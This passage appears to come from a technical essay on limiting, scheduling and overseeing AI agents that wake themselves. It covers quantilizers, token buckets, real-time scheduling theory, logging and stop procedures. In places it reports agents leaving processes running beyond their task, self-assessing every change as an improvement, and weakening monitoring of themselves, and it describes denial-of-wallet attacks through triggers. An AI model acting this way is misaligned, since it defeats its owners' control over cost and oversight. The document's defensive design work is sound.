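Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to, since a maximiser would also meet the target. Sally could avoid the problem by choosing her whole strategy in advance, but then she would behave like a maximiser without rewriting herself.

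A limit on an agent has to cover everything it starts, including processes that continue after the agent has met its goal. Today's assistants don't usually rewrite their own models, but they can start such processes. For example, an assistant that has found its owner a cheap flight may leave behind a script that keeps checking the airline's prices every second. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* similarly notes that an agent with limited goals may still contain a subprocess that tries to improve something as far as possible.

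Taylor et al. use the term "mild optimization" for the wider aim of building an agent that tries hard enough to do its job well and no harder. The best-known attempt is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks a set of ordinary plans and picks at random from, say, the top 1%, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original set. If one ordinary plan in a million involves a week of verification, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. But an agent that decides every half hour makes 17,520 decisions a year, so it could still choose a week of verification once or twice in that time.

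According to Taylor et al., the main difficulty is finding a set of plans whose top 1% will probably do the job while a random choice from the set remains safe. According to Arbital, quantilizers still have an important advantage because, unlike satisficers, they are not indifferent between staying as they are and becoming maximisers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes both satisficers and quantilizers among ways to limit optimization. The hope is that an agent must search harder to find a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its designers wanted.

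The more direct answer is to penalize computation, which is what stopped the tax agent after two checks. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) explains that the economist Reinhard Selten objected to this approach because optimizing an unfamiliar problem leads to the endless regress described earlier. As before, the agent can avoid the regress by accepting a rough estimate.

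A rough estimate doesn't guarantee a limit on computation, because the earlier bound on the expected number of computations holds only if the agent values them correctly. An agent that wrongly expects to gain $1 from every ten-cent check will keep paying for checks. A price also gives the agent a reason to move its computation somewhere the price doesn't apply. Taylor et al. raise the same concern about agents with limited capabilities, which might outsource computation or acquire more resources. An owner who needs a guaranteed limit has to enforce it through the harness.

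### Limits that a harness can impose

A harness can count runs, minutes and tokens without judging whether they were worthwhile. The simplest limit is a cap on how long each run can last. An example in the documentation for Paperclip, software that organises agents into a simulated company, sets the cap at 15 minutes. When the time is up, the harness signals the agent's program to stop, then forces it to close if it is still running 15 seconds later. The cap stops runs that would otherwise never end, but it can also interrupt useful work, so the agent should save its progress as it goes.

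A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. Paperclip sets a minimum gap of 30 seconds between scheduled wake-ups, much as control engineers use a gap to stop a trigger from firing endlessly. That still allows 2,880 wake-ups a day, which would cost about $52 at the earlier price of just under two cents a check. A much longer gap would reduce the bill but make the agent slow to respond when two urgent events arrive together.

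A token bucket handles bursts better. The tokens here are permits to wake up and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads. The bucket holds at most *b* permits, the harness adds *r* an hour until it is full, and each wake-up uses one. If the bucket is empty, the event waits in the inbox for the next permit. In any period of *W* hours, the agent can wake at most

*b* + *rW*

times. With a bucket of 20 and two new permits an hour, that is 20 + 2 × 24 = 68 wake-ups in a day. Enforcing the same daily maximum with a minimum gap would take a gap of about 21 minutes. If 20 urgent events then arrived at once and each needed its own run, the last would wait almost seven hours. With a full bucket, the harness can start on all of them immediately.

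The bucket also makes the agent's maximum spending easy to calculate. If each run costs at most $0.25, the agent can spend no more than $17 in any day and $89 in any week. A daily budget gives a similar guarantee more directly, because it limits money instead of wake-ups. But it doesn't spread the spending over the day, so a faulty agent can use up the whole budget early in the day.

Quiet hours limit when an agent wakes. A sample configuration from OpenClaw allows heartbeats only between 8 a.m. and midnight, which cuts a half-hourly schedule from 48 checks a day to 32. An event just after midnight may then wait almost eight hours. The delay does little harm if only the sleeping owner could have dealt with the event, but a lot if the agent could have restarted a failed server by itself.

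#### Longer waits after empty checks

Many programs wait longer after each check that finds nothing. This makes sense if the agent is unsure how often events occur, because each empty check is evidence that they are rare. If the agent knows that events come at a steady rate, an empty check is no reason to wait longer.

That evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a new agent expects one event a day, and its uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution. After three days without an event, it should expect one event every four days. The square-root rule then doubles the interval between checks.

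Doubling the wait after every empty check reduces computation far more. An agent that starts at half an hour and has a maximum wait of eight hours would reach the maximum on its first quiet day and make six checks instead of 48. But the first important message after a quiet spell could go unread for eight hours. The owner should set the maximum according to how late a response can be, and the harness should return to short waits as soon as a check finds something.

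Doubling the wait suits failed calls better, because a failed call reveals nothing about the source and another made soon afterward is likely to fail too. AWS's *Agent tool serving cost optimization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that unlimited retries can turn a brief fault into a "retry storm" that adds costs without fixing anything. It advises increasing the wait between retries up to a maximum, and using automatic cutoffs. In a day-long outage, an agent that retries every minute makes 1,440 calls, while one that starts with a one-minute wait and doubles it up to an hour makes 28.

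#### Tasks that expire

An expiry date protects an owner who forgets a task. According to Anthropic, a recurring task in a Claude Code session runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. If the task makes a two-cent check every five minutes, forgetting it costs the owner about $40. Without an expiry date, it would cost about $2,100 in a year.

Anthropic also limits a session to 50 scheduled tasks. If a task comes due several times while the agent is busy, the task runs only once, when the agent is free.

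These limits matter more when the work has no natural end. If a user starts a Claude Code loop without saying what to do, the agent's default instructions are to finish existing work first. If nothing is pending, it may look for bugs or simplify code, but it is not allowed to start new projects. Even with that restriction, a bug hunt has no natural end, because another search could always find something the last one missed.

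### Lessons from real-time systems

Engineers of real-time systems, such as the computer that controls a car's brakes, faced a similar problem decades ago. Such a computer must finish its regular tasks on time and also handle irregular requests, such as a mechanic's diagnostic query, without letting a burst of them delay the brakes. The usual solution is to give irregular work a fixed allowance of processor time, called a "server" in this field.

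A sporadic server restores time to its allowance one period after irregular work began using it. If the allowance is two milliseconds every ten, and a request starts at millisecond 100 and uses one millisecond, the server restores that millisecond at 110. No matter when requests arrive, engineers can plan as if the computer had one more regular task that took two milliseconds out of every ten.

A constant-bandwidth server is less strict. When the allowance for irregular work runs out, the server refills it at once but postpones that work's deadline by one period. The processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline, so any waiting tasks that are now due sooner run first. If nothing else is waiting, the irregular work continues.

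A token bucket resembles a sporadic server, except that it counts wake-ups and the server measures the time they take. This matters when runs vary in length, because 68 runs cost $1.36 at two cents each but $68 at $1 each. If the harness can't cap individual runs tightly, its bucket should count money or text tokens instead of wake-ups.

The constant-bandwidth server suits a company that runs models on its own machines. The company's agents can use spare capacity at night for almost nothing, as long as they give way when customers need it. A strict allowance makes more sense for an owner who pays for each call to a model, because going over the allowance always adds to the bill.

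### A hard cap or a rising price

A hard spending cap has no effect until the money runs out, so the agent spends it on whichever events come first. The alternative is for the agent to require a greater expected benefit from each call as the budget shrinks, which saves the remaining calls for more important events.

Suppose an agent can afford ten model calls a day at $0.10 each, and 40 events a day might justify one. A filter accurately estimates what the agent would gain from a call about each event, and the estimates are spread evenly between $0 and $1. With only a hard cap on calls, the agent makes one whenever the gain would exceed the $0.10 price. It uses its ten calls on roughly the first 11 events and ignores the rest of the day's events. After paying for the calls, it gains $4.50.

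If the agent treats each call as if it cost $0.75, only about a quarter of events justify one. On some days fewer than ten events qualify and some calls go unused, but the average gain is $6.91. An agent that knew the whole day's events in advance could gain $7.66, so a sensible fixed price achieves most of the possible gain.

The price can also follow the budget. In this example, a reasonable price in dollars is

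1 − (calls left ÷ events still expected),

with a minimum of $0.10. It starts at $0.75. If the agent uses seven calls on the first ten events, the price rises to $0.90. If it has used only two by the thirtieth event, the price falls to $0.20, because saving calls that will expire at midnight has little value. PORA, the system that chooses how long to reason at each step, applies the same idea to the tokens within a single task.

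A rising price still depends on the agent's estimates. If a faulty filter assigns every event a value of $1, the price won't block any calls until the budget is gone. An owner can use the price to decide which events get a call, and add a hard cap to limit the damage if the estimates are wrong.

Once an agent has used up its budget, it notices nothing new until it gets more. Suppose the limit is 20 runs a day, and the agent normally uses 12. On a busy day with three events an hour, it runs out in under seven hours, and about 52 events go unnoticed until at least the next day. The budget therefore fails on the days when the agent has the most to do. Some of those events can wait, but a server failure needs attention sooner, and the agent may never notice a price that drops and recovers overnight.

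An agent that overspends can be stopped for longer when its budget covers a longer period. Paperclip sets monthly budgets. When an agent exceeds its budget, Paperclip alerts the people in charge, and the agent stays paused until a person resumes it. If a fault uses up the month's money on the third day and nobody responds, the agent could be paused for four weeks. A daily share of the monthly budget would limit the pause to a day. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran out of money in ReLiveGym with most of the month left.

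The harness can reduce what the agent misses by reserving part of the budget for urgent event triggers. It can also keep the filters running after the model has stopped, since they use little computation. If a filter then finds something important, the harness can send the owner a plain message without calling the model.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

An agent could try to keep to a budget by itself, but it would have to judge when further work has stopped being useful. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this kind of judgement by asking an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from properties of the site such as its length and number of steps. The agent couldn't see the simulator or reach it over the network.

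In each cycle the agent made a change, and one of three judges decided whether to keep it. The first judge relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the changed files and a record of its earlier verdicts. The third was the simulator, which kept a change only if sign-ups rose. Park and Choi ran each version three times for six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

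| Judge | Changes kept that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | None, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In all 54 cycles, the agent said its change was an improvement, so an instruction to continue while the work was making progress would never have stopped it. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three lowered them to 91. The later changes followed standard marketing advice, such as adding a customer's testimonial, and looked just as sensible as the earlier ones.

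The stronger model was more critical but also rejected 37.5% of real improvements. It did much better when it could see the evidence. The model made no mistakes on a second task, where the site had to meet five requirements that anyone could confirm by reading the files. Even on that task, half the changes the agent approved by itself achieved nothing.

Measuring the real result protected the website but didn't save computation, because 56% of cycles failed to improve the site whichever judge was used. To save computation, the harness also has to use the measurement to stop the loop. A rule that ended the loop after two consecutive cycles without a measured gain would have stopped the run described above after its fifth cycle.

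This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the errors depends on how the simulator scores a page. Park and Choi tested who should judge progress, not spending limits. But they report a similar pattern on a real consumer website, where an agent worked for six weeks and judged its own cycles by whether they produced new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. The agent noticed the lack of progress, but it could count that observation as new analysis and continue.

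A firm limit therefore has to be enforced by a program that the agent can't change or persuade. AWS recommends enforcing cutoffs on tool calls at the gateway the calls pass through, rather than in the agent's own code. The same gateway could count every call to the model, including calls from scripts and other agents that the agent has started.

Some existing limits are weaker than they appear. Paperclip's documentation describes its budgets as hard, but the agents report their own costs, so an agent that fails to report a cost could exceed its budget. The harness also checks budgets between heartbeats, so a run already under way can overspend. In Claude Code, recurring tasks expire after seven days, but users can extend a task by cancelling and recreating it. The model has tools to do both, so the expiry is a firm limit only if renewal requires the owner's approval.

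### Outsiders who can wake the agent

Event triggers let other people decide when an agent computes. If every email triggers a check, someone can run up the owner's bill by sending 10,000 emails, which costs the sender almost nothing. Security engineers call this a denial-of-wallet attack. At $0.018 each, the 10,000 checks cost the owner $180, or $3,000 if each check reads a long conversation history at the earlier price of $0.30.

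An attacker can also make each run longer, for example with a message that asks the agent to compare hundreds of documents. A cap on each run limits the computation one such message can trigger, and a token bucket limits how many messages the agent reads, so together they limit the total computation.

But the attacker can also use these limits to delay or block real events. If a bucket holds 20 permits and gains two an hour, the attacker can empty it with 20 junk messages and keep it empty with two more an hour. The owner pays little more than a dollar a day, but a real emergency has to wait behind the junk. Limits that discard events are worse. For example, Anthropic's cloud tasks drop GitHub events above an hourly cap, so an outsider who can create enough of them may cause important ones to be dropped.

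Separate buckets prevent most of this. The owner could give known contacts a bucket of 15 with 1.5 new permits an hour, and everyone else a bucket of 5 with one new permit every two hours. The daily maximum is still 68, but strangers can use only 17 of those wake-ups. All strangers should share one bucket, because an attacker can easily create a new address for every message. The harness also has to verify who sent each message, or an attacker could pose as a known contact and use the larger bucket.

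Loops that use a lot of computation can also start without an attacker. Suppose two people's assistants answer every email, and one thanks the other for confirming a meeting. The other replies, which wakes the first again. If each reply takes a minute, each assistant runs 720 times a day until someone notices. A harness can prevent this by labelling the messages its agent sends and not waking the agent for automatic replies to them.

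## How far each kind of schedule can be predicted

A cap limits how much an agent can compute, but on most days the agent will stay far below it. The agent's owner may also want to know when it will next start work, and whether its behaviour last week predicts next week's. Three measurements cover most of these questions. The ceiling is the largest number of wake-ups possible in a given period. The forecast is how accurately, and how far ahead, someone can predict when the agent will wake. Repeatability is how similarly the agent behaves when it meets the same events again.

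A schedule can do well on one of these and badly on another. The figures below apply if runs are short and ordinary code operates the event trigger.

| Schedule | Ceiling per day | Forecast | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, every 30 minutes | 48 | Exact, any distance ahead | Same times every run |
| Event trigger, five-minute minimum gap | 288 | Probabilities only | Same times if events are the same |
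| Self-triggering by formula, five-minute minimum gap | 288 | Exact for the next wake-up | Same times if readings are the same |
| Self-triggering by a language model, delays of one minute to one hour | 1,440 | Exact for the next wake-up | Times differ even if events are the same |

### The case for the clock

Kopetz (2002), in *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing*, argues for building safety-critical machines such as cars and aircraft around a timetable. In a time-triggered system, a clock shared by all the computers starts every task, regardless of the data. The designers also work out the longest time each task can take, so they know in advance when it will start and the latest it can end.

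Kopetz gives, as one example, a car in which a separate computer controls the brake at each wheel. The four computers exchange messages at fixed times. If one fails, the other three detect the failure as soon as its message is overdue, and they shift the braking force to the remaining wheels. Without a timetable, they couldn't tell from a missing message whether the computer had failed or just had no message to send.

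An agent that checks every half hour gives its owner the same safeguard. If it records every check, the owner can notice a fault within about half an hour because a record will be missing. This is harder with an agent that wakes only for important emails, which arrive at random 12 times a day on average. About 1% of the gaps between emails last longer than 9.2 hours. An owner who investigates every silence that reaches that length will have a false alarm roughly every eight days, and will still take nine hours to notice a real fault.

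A time-triggered system is also easier to test, because its timetable allows fewer possible sequences of events and testers can reproduce each one. Kopetz concludes that such systems are "as predictable as time". In an event-triggered system, the order of tasks depends on outside events. Its designers must assume how often those events will occur, both normally and at peak times, and their predictions fail if the assumption is wrong.

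Critics usually object that such systems waste capacity and respond late to rare events. Kopetz requires enough computing power for the heaviest specified load, even if every fault the designers planned for occurs at once, so much of that power normally sits idle. He answers that computing keeps getting cheaper. This is less convincing for an agent that pays for each model call, because every unneeded check adds to its bill, whereas a car's processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

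Albert (2004), in *Comparison of Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Concepts with Regard to Distributed Control Systems*, measured the delay on two versions of a network used in cars. One control unit detected an emergency, sent a message to another and waited for the reply. With no other traffic, this took 0.774 milliseconds on the event-triggered version. On the time-triggered version, whose timetable repeated every millisecond, it took about 1.6 milliseconds on average, because the message had to wait for its slot. When the system was busy with other work, delays became irregular on the event-triggered version but stayed almost the same on the time-triggered one.

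Albert also points out that a timetable is inflexible, because its designers must know every task in advance. Some car networks therefore reserve part of each cycle for unplanned messages. TTTech (2023), a company that makes time-triggered systems, says that modern safety-critical systems benefit most from combining the two designs. An agent can combine them by waking every hour and allowing at most 20 event-triggered wake-ups a day. It then wakes between 24 and 44 times a day, and its owner knows 24 of those times in advance.

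### What outside events do to a forecast

An agent with an event trigger wakes as irregularly as the events around it occur. With a minimum gap of five minutes, it can wake about 288 times on the worst day, even if it usually wakes 12 times. This limit is useful for calculating the largest possible bill, but it is a poor estimate of how often the agent will wake on an ordinary day.

If the 12 daily events arrive independently and at random, the next wake-up is two hours away on average, and 90% of the time it is between six minutes and six hours away. Even if the agent has already slept for three hours, the remaining wait is still two hours on average. The daily total is easier to forecast and falls between 6 and 19 on about 96% of days. Real emails tend to come in bursts, which makes daily totals more variable than this.

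Kopetz (2013) states that guarantees about timing are possible only in a "closed-world system", where the number of clients is limited and known beforehand. An agent with a public email address is not in a closed world, because anyone may send it any number of messages. Its harness can cap the computation and let messages wait, or answer every message promptly and let the bill grow, but it can't guarantee both a maximum bill and a maximum delay.

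A self-triggering agent sets its next wake-up before it goes to sleep, so that wake-up can be predicted exactly. Later ones depend on what the agent finds when it wakes. In the earlier example of a disk that is 60% full, the agent will wake in exactly six hours. If nobody deletes any files, the disk will then be between 60% full and its 90% threshold, and the next wait could be anything up to six hours. The second wake-up will therefore come between 6 and 12 hours from now, and the third between 6 and 18.

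### Proofs about the timing of triggers

Control theorists can forecast some triggers much further ahead. If a machine follows known equations between readings and nothing outside disturbs it, each reading determines exactly when the trigger will next fire. An observer with a reading and the equations can therefore calculate the whole sequence of wake-ups.

Gleizer and Mazo (2021), in *Computing the sampling performance of event-triggered control*, observed that most of the evidence that triggers save readings came from simulations. They devised a way to calculate the smallest long-run average gap between readings, for triggers that a computer tests at regular clock ticks. It uses a finite automaton, which is a model with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

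1. Choose a length, say three, and find every sequence of three successive gaps that the machine can produce. Each sequence becomes a state.
2. Draw an arrow from one state to another if the last two gaps of one match the first two gaps of the other, as in dominoes.
3. Find the loop of arrows with the smallest average gap. The machine's true average can't be lower, because the automaton includes everything the machine can do.
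4. Test whether the machine can actually repeat that loop forever. If so, the answer is exact. If not, repeat the process with longer sequences.

In one example, a machine's gaps are always one or two ticks long. If we look only at single gaps, any order seems possible. If we look at pairs, we find that a one-tick gap never follows a two-tick gap, though every other pair is possible. The gaps must therefore settle at one tick or at two. The smallest average gap is one tick, but only a few exceptional starting states produce it. After the slightest disturbance to such a state, the gaps eventually become two ticks, so two is the more useful forecast.

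A repeating pattern may be too long to notice in a short observation. *Computing the average inter-sample time of event-triggered control using quantitative automata* (de Albuquerque Gleizer and Mazo, 2021) describes a machine with only two variables whose pattern repeated after 27 or 28 gaps, depending on how the trigger was set, so the first 20 wake-ups would have shown no repetition. With another setting, the gaps could settle at six, seven or eight ticks, depending on where the machine started. The calculations took under six minutes for this machine, but up to 51 minutes for one with three variables.

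#### Regular and chaotic patterns

Some triggers never settle into a pattern. In *Chaos and Order in Event-Triggered Control*, de Albuquerque Gleizer and Mazo (2022) varied only σ, the relative error the trigger tolerates before it requires a new reading. When they set σ to 0.32 and tested the trigger continuously, the gaps between readings settled at about 0.39 time units. At 0.5, they settled into a repeating pattern of four gaps. At 0.6, the timing became chaotic, meaning two almost identical starting states eventually lead to very different gaps.

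Testing the trigger only at clock ticks made the timing chaotic even at 0.32. The researchers' model of this case contained 9,271 different sequences of ten gaps. Much about the timing was still predictable. Simulations put the long-run average gap at 0.417 time units, and the shortest gap that keeps recurring from typical starting states is 0.3. Each reading determines the next gap exactly, but any error in measuring the starting state, however small, eventually makes the forecast unreliable.

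de Albuquerque Gleizer and Mazo also proved that predictability can limit savings. Suppose that a trigger tested at clock ticks brings the machine to its target and settles into a stable repeating pattern. A fixed timetable with the same pattern will then bring the machine to its target too, so an engineer could copy the pattern and discard the trigger. For such a trigger to need fewer readings than every workable timetable, its timing must never settle into a stable repeating pattern. The chaotic trigger achieves this, because its average gap of 0.417 is longer than any regular interval that would keep the machine stable.

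The comparison covers only whether the machine reaches its target and how many readings it needs, so a trigger may still get the machine there faster than the timetable. The results apply only to linear systems, in which doubling the starting deviation doubles every later deviation, and only when the controller can measure every variable. The methods extend to nonlinear machines that settle at a target and behave almost linearly near it. For a model of a jet engine, the calculation put the smallest average gap between 8.882 and 8.892 ticks. *Asymptotic Behavior of Inter-Event Times in Planar Systems under Event-Triggered Control* (2022) gives conditions under which the gaps settle to a constant, but only for linear systems with two variables.

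It is an open question whether the conclusions about chaos hold when there are outside disturbances. For an assistant, disturbances are most of what matters, because no equation determines when a client will write. The methods are more useful for a group of machines that share a network. De Albuquerque Gleizer (2022), in *Timing is everything*, used them to schedule several controllers so that their messages don't collide. The scheduler can schedule a reading earlier than the trigger would, without making the machine unstable.

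### When a language model chooses the time

No such proof covers a schedule that a language model sets. The proofs require a rule that gives exactly one gap for each reading. A model's output depends on thousands of words of instructions and history. It is also usually generated partly at random, so the same history can produce a gap of ten minutes in one run and an hour in another.

The harness can still guarantee limits on the number of wake-ups without knowing anything about the model. If it accepts only delays between one minute and one hour, and runs are short, the agent will make between 24 and 1,440 timed wake-ups a day. A token bucket can lower the maximum. The owner can only estimate where the agent will fall within this range, using repeated runs.

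One way to do so is to record a day's events and replay them to the agent several times. If *N* is the number of wake-ups in a day, its variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(*N*) = Var(E[*N* | events]) + E[Var(*N* | events)].

The first part of the variance comes from differences between days, and the second from differences between runs on the same day. Both are zero with a fixed timer, and only the first remains with an event trigger. If the daily number of wake-ups has a standard deviation of 10, and replaying the same day gives a standard deviation of 6, the model's own variability accounts for 36% of the variance. Even an owner who knew every email in advance could reduce the typical forecasting error only from 10 to 6.

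Differences in score between repeated ReLiveGym trials suggest that the model's share can be large. Replays are also limited because recorded events can't change in response to the agent's actions. The same later messages arrive whether or not the agent answers an email.

Repeated runs are a weak guide to rare failures. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without failing, its owner can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below

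1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

That is 39% after six runs, 9.5% after 30 and 1% after 300. A simpler rule works for the number of wake-ups, whatever the distribution of daily totals. If the days are interchangeable, the chance that the next day has more wake-ups than any of the *n* days so far is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so after 19 days it is at most 5%.

Both calculations assume that conditions stay the same, so they no longer hold if the provider updates the model, the owner rewrites the instructions or a stranger starts sending junk. The owner can avoid some of this uncertainty by having the model write a scheduling program once, instead of choosing a delay after every run. The program may be bad, but it will choose the same times given the same data, and the owner can test it on last month's events before using it.

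### Knowing when the agent will compute but not what it will do

Kopetz treats correct timing and correct results as separate requirements, and an agent can be predictable in one but not the other. A thermostat switches on at irregular times but does only one thing. A language-model agent with a half-hourly timer starts at 48 known times a day, but each time it might send a message, change a file or do nothing.

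A cap on the length of each run makes the timing more predictable. If the agent wakes on the hour and half-hour and no run can last more than 15 minutes, the model is certain to be idle from quarter past to half past. Its owner could use that time to change the agent's files without interfering with a run. But a script the agent left running might still act then, and the schedule doesn't limit what the agent does during a run.

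Something is more likely to go wrong on days with more wake-ups. If each wake-up carries an independent 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one in a day is 1.2% with 12 wake-ups, 4.7% with 48, and 25% with 288. An owner who has judged an agent by its ordinary days may therefore badly underestimate the risk on its busiest day.

### What a simpler schedule costs

The best schedule is sometimes also the most predictable. If events arrive at a constant rate and the agent learns nothing between checks, it can't do better than a fixed timer. An optimal schedule becomes hard to predict when it uses information that the observer doesn't have. In Hansen and Cohen's example of a process that breaks down, the best policy was a table of five waiting times. Even with the table, an observer would need to know the state of the process to tell when the next check was due.

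When a program learns a policy by trial and error, people may also be unable to understand the policy itself. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents AI-Interpret, a method for describing near-optimal policies for choosing which computations to perform. It groups similar examples of a policy's choices, looks for the largest set of groups that a simple, high-performing rule can describe, and turns that rule into a flowchart. In three large experiments, people who received the flowcharts planned and decided better. Skirzyński and colleagues wanted to improve human decisions, not to make agents predictable, but someone who can follow a rule by hand can also work out what an agent using it will do. However, the rule ignores the examples that don't fit.

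For the timing of checks, the price of simplicity is often small. Suppose that a harness allows only intervals of half an hour, one hour, two hours, four hours and so on, doubling each time. If the best interval lies within that range, the nearest permitted one is wrong by a factor of at most √2. Under the square-root rule, this raises the combined loss from checking and delay by at most

(√2 + 1/√2)/2 − 1 ≈ 6%.

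For the ageing machine described earlier, using one fixed interval instead of the best schedule added about 11%. The penalty is larger when the need to act appears suddenly and monitoring can detect it with little computation. For a quantity that wanders at random, the best clock gives a combined loss 73% higher than the best trigger.

As a compromise, the agent can choose an interval from a short list once a day and keep to it until midnight. Its owner then knows every remaining wake-up time that day, and the agent can still adapt from one day to the next. If the number of important emails suddenly quadruples, the combined loss for that day will be only 25% higher than necessary.

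## How people can follow and stop an agent that wakes itself

Even if an owner can predict every wake-up, someone still has to find out what the agent did and be able to stop it. This overseer may be the owner or an employee responsible for dozens of agents. Overseeing an agent is harder when it starts its own work, because a run may begin while nobody is watching, and the agent may schedule its next run before anyone reads about the current one.

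### What an overseer needs to see

An overseer needs a list of everything that could wake the agent. Docker's scheduling tool for agents can list each active schedule and when it will next run, and Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes similar functions for programmers. A list of timers is incomplete if an email rule or another agent can also wake the agent. The overseer should be able to read the list without asking the model, which might leave something out.

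People also need a record of why each run started. A run at 3 a.m. might come from a planned backup, a stranger's email or a timer the agent set for itself, and each calls for a different response. Paperclip records whether a schedule, a person or another program started the run. It also stores the start and end times, the tokens used and a snapshot of the agent's tasks and remaining budget.

The agent should also record checks that end in no action, or the overseer can't tell whether it had nothing to do or was broken. Storing only "nothing to do" isn't enough. If the agent read the inbox but couldn't log in to the calendar, the record should include the failed login.

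For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the agents they use. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. A check that changes nothing leaves no such trace unless the harness logs it.

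### Stopping more than the current run

Ending a run does not stop an agent that has already set a timer for the next one. Restarting the program clears the schedules in Docker's system but not in Cloudflare's. An overseer who is used to stopping Docker agents by restarting them may therefore fail to stop a Cloudflare agent that way.

Timers are only part of the problem. Events may be waiting in the inbox, a script from an earlier run may still be working, and another agent may assign a new task. A full stop should therefore happen in this order:

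1. Block all new wake-ups, whatever their source.
2. End the current run, along with any scripts and other agents it started.
3. Suspend the timers and triggers, and keep waiting events in the inbox.
4. Withdraw the agent's logins and access keys, in case something is still running.

If the overseer ends the current run before blocking new ones, a waiting event may start another run before the block takes effect. Blocking new runs is too slow on its own in an emergency. Paperclip's documentation recommends pausing between heartbeats so that work doesn't stop halfway, but under its example limit of 15 minutes per run, an agent that is deleting files could continue for most of that time.

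Some products let people pause a whole schedule. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a user can pause, resume or archive a scheduled agent at any time. Pausing keeps the list of timers and triggers, and the overseer may need that list to work out what went wrong.

Ding and colleagues describe agents that, when restarted from a saved state, repeat a step they had already completed. Because the model words its request slightly differently the second time, the outside service may treat it as new and make a second payment. The harness should therefore record completed actions outside the saved state and check that record before repeating anything. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo a payment or an email it has already sent. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any way of reversing the effects of a bad record.

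The stop mechanism has to work without the agent's cooperation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own behaviour. An agent with access to the stop mechanism could disable it for the same reason, without intending to escape control.

### Triggers that outlast their permission

A trigger can keep firing after the permission for it has ended. Suppose a manager tells an assistant in March to send the weekly sales figures to a contractor. The contract ends in May, but the timer still fires every Monday. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the overseer sees successful runs.

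Ding and colleagues treat this as a failure of authority. They argue that a stored trigger needs the same information as any other stored item that can affect an agent's actions, including who authorised it, where it came from, and which users, tools and times it covers. An action that someone authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. Only 72 of the 435 works they examined address authority. The few benchmarks for unprompted action test whether an agent remembers to act, but not whether it still has permission.

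The harness can reduce this risk by checking permission when the trigger fires as well as when someone creates it. In the example, it would check whether the manager is still responsible for the figures and whether the contractor may still receive them. An expiry date alone protects less. If the task expired after six months, the contractor would keep receiving confidential figures for about four months after the contract ended.

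An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. In the survey's example, a user prefers fast checkout, and over many purchases the agent may come to treat this preference as permission to skip confirmation. One remedy the survey describes is to let the user's original request set the limit of the agent's authority, which later steps can narrow but never widen. Under this rule, a run started by a timer would have no more authority than the run in which the agent set that timer.

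### Quiet hours and chosen silence

An agent may send no messages at night because its user has forbidden them or because the model has decided each time not to send one. The user sees the same thing in both cases, but only the ban is a limit. Even 30 nights in a row without a message are weak evidence that the model will send none on the next night.

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines this difference in the code of AI companions, agents that people treat as friends or partners. It compares twelve open-source projects, some of them companions and others assistants built from the same parts. A companion called pulse has both kinds of silence. Its timer doesn't wake the model during quiet periods, which the user sets by the clock or by hand. At other times, the timer wakes the model, which can explore, create something, contact the user or rest.

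The projects also differ in what decides whether an unrequested message reaches the user:

| Project | What can hold a message back | What makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Miru | A check of the user's recent activity | Code |
| Sentient | Quiet hours | Code |
| N.E.K.O | The user has said goodbye | Code |
| GAIA | An instruction to end a mistaken background run silently | The model |
| dylan-heartbeat | A marker meaning "no action" | The model |

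The last design, dylan-heartbeat, is the least cautious. It normally sends any model output other than the marker to the user's phone, so if the model writes an explanation of why no message is needed, the user may receive that explanation.

An agent may keep working during quiet hours. Sentient delays notifications during quiet hours, but it can revise its stored information while the user is idle. OpenClaw has an optional job that moves recent information into long-term memory without notifying the user. An owner who wants to limit computation therefore has to block wake-ups as well as messages.

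Declining a message may not prevent the next one. When a user turns down an invitation to play a game with N.E.K.O, code makes N.E.K.O wait longer before inviting them again. An assistant called Leon first has a model judge whether the reply was a refusal, and the model could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or fail to recognize it as one. GAIA's instructions tell the model not to repeat declined offers, but no code enforces this.

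Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they did not measure how often any of these limits failed. They argue that users should be able to tell which limits are enforced by code and which depend on the model following instructions. An overseer's records could make the same distinction by marking each silent check as blocked by the harness or declined by the model.

### More records than anyone can read

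Complete records can also take too long to read. If 50 agents each check 48 times a day, they leave 2,400 records a day, which would take 20 hours to read at 30 seconds each. The overseer therefore has to decide what to look at and when, just as each agent does.

Suppose that 2% of a day's 2,400 checks led to an action and the overseer has one hour a day to review them. Reading the 48 records of actions takes 24 minutes. In the remaining 36 minutes, the overseer can read 72 of the 2,352 silent checks, those that led to no action, or about 3%. If the agent wrongly ignores one event every day, an overseer who picks silent checks at random will need about three weeks to have an even chance of finding an example. A filter can improve on this by picking out silent checks where, say, an email came from an important client.

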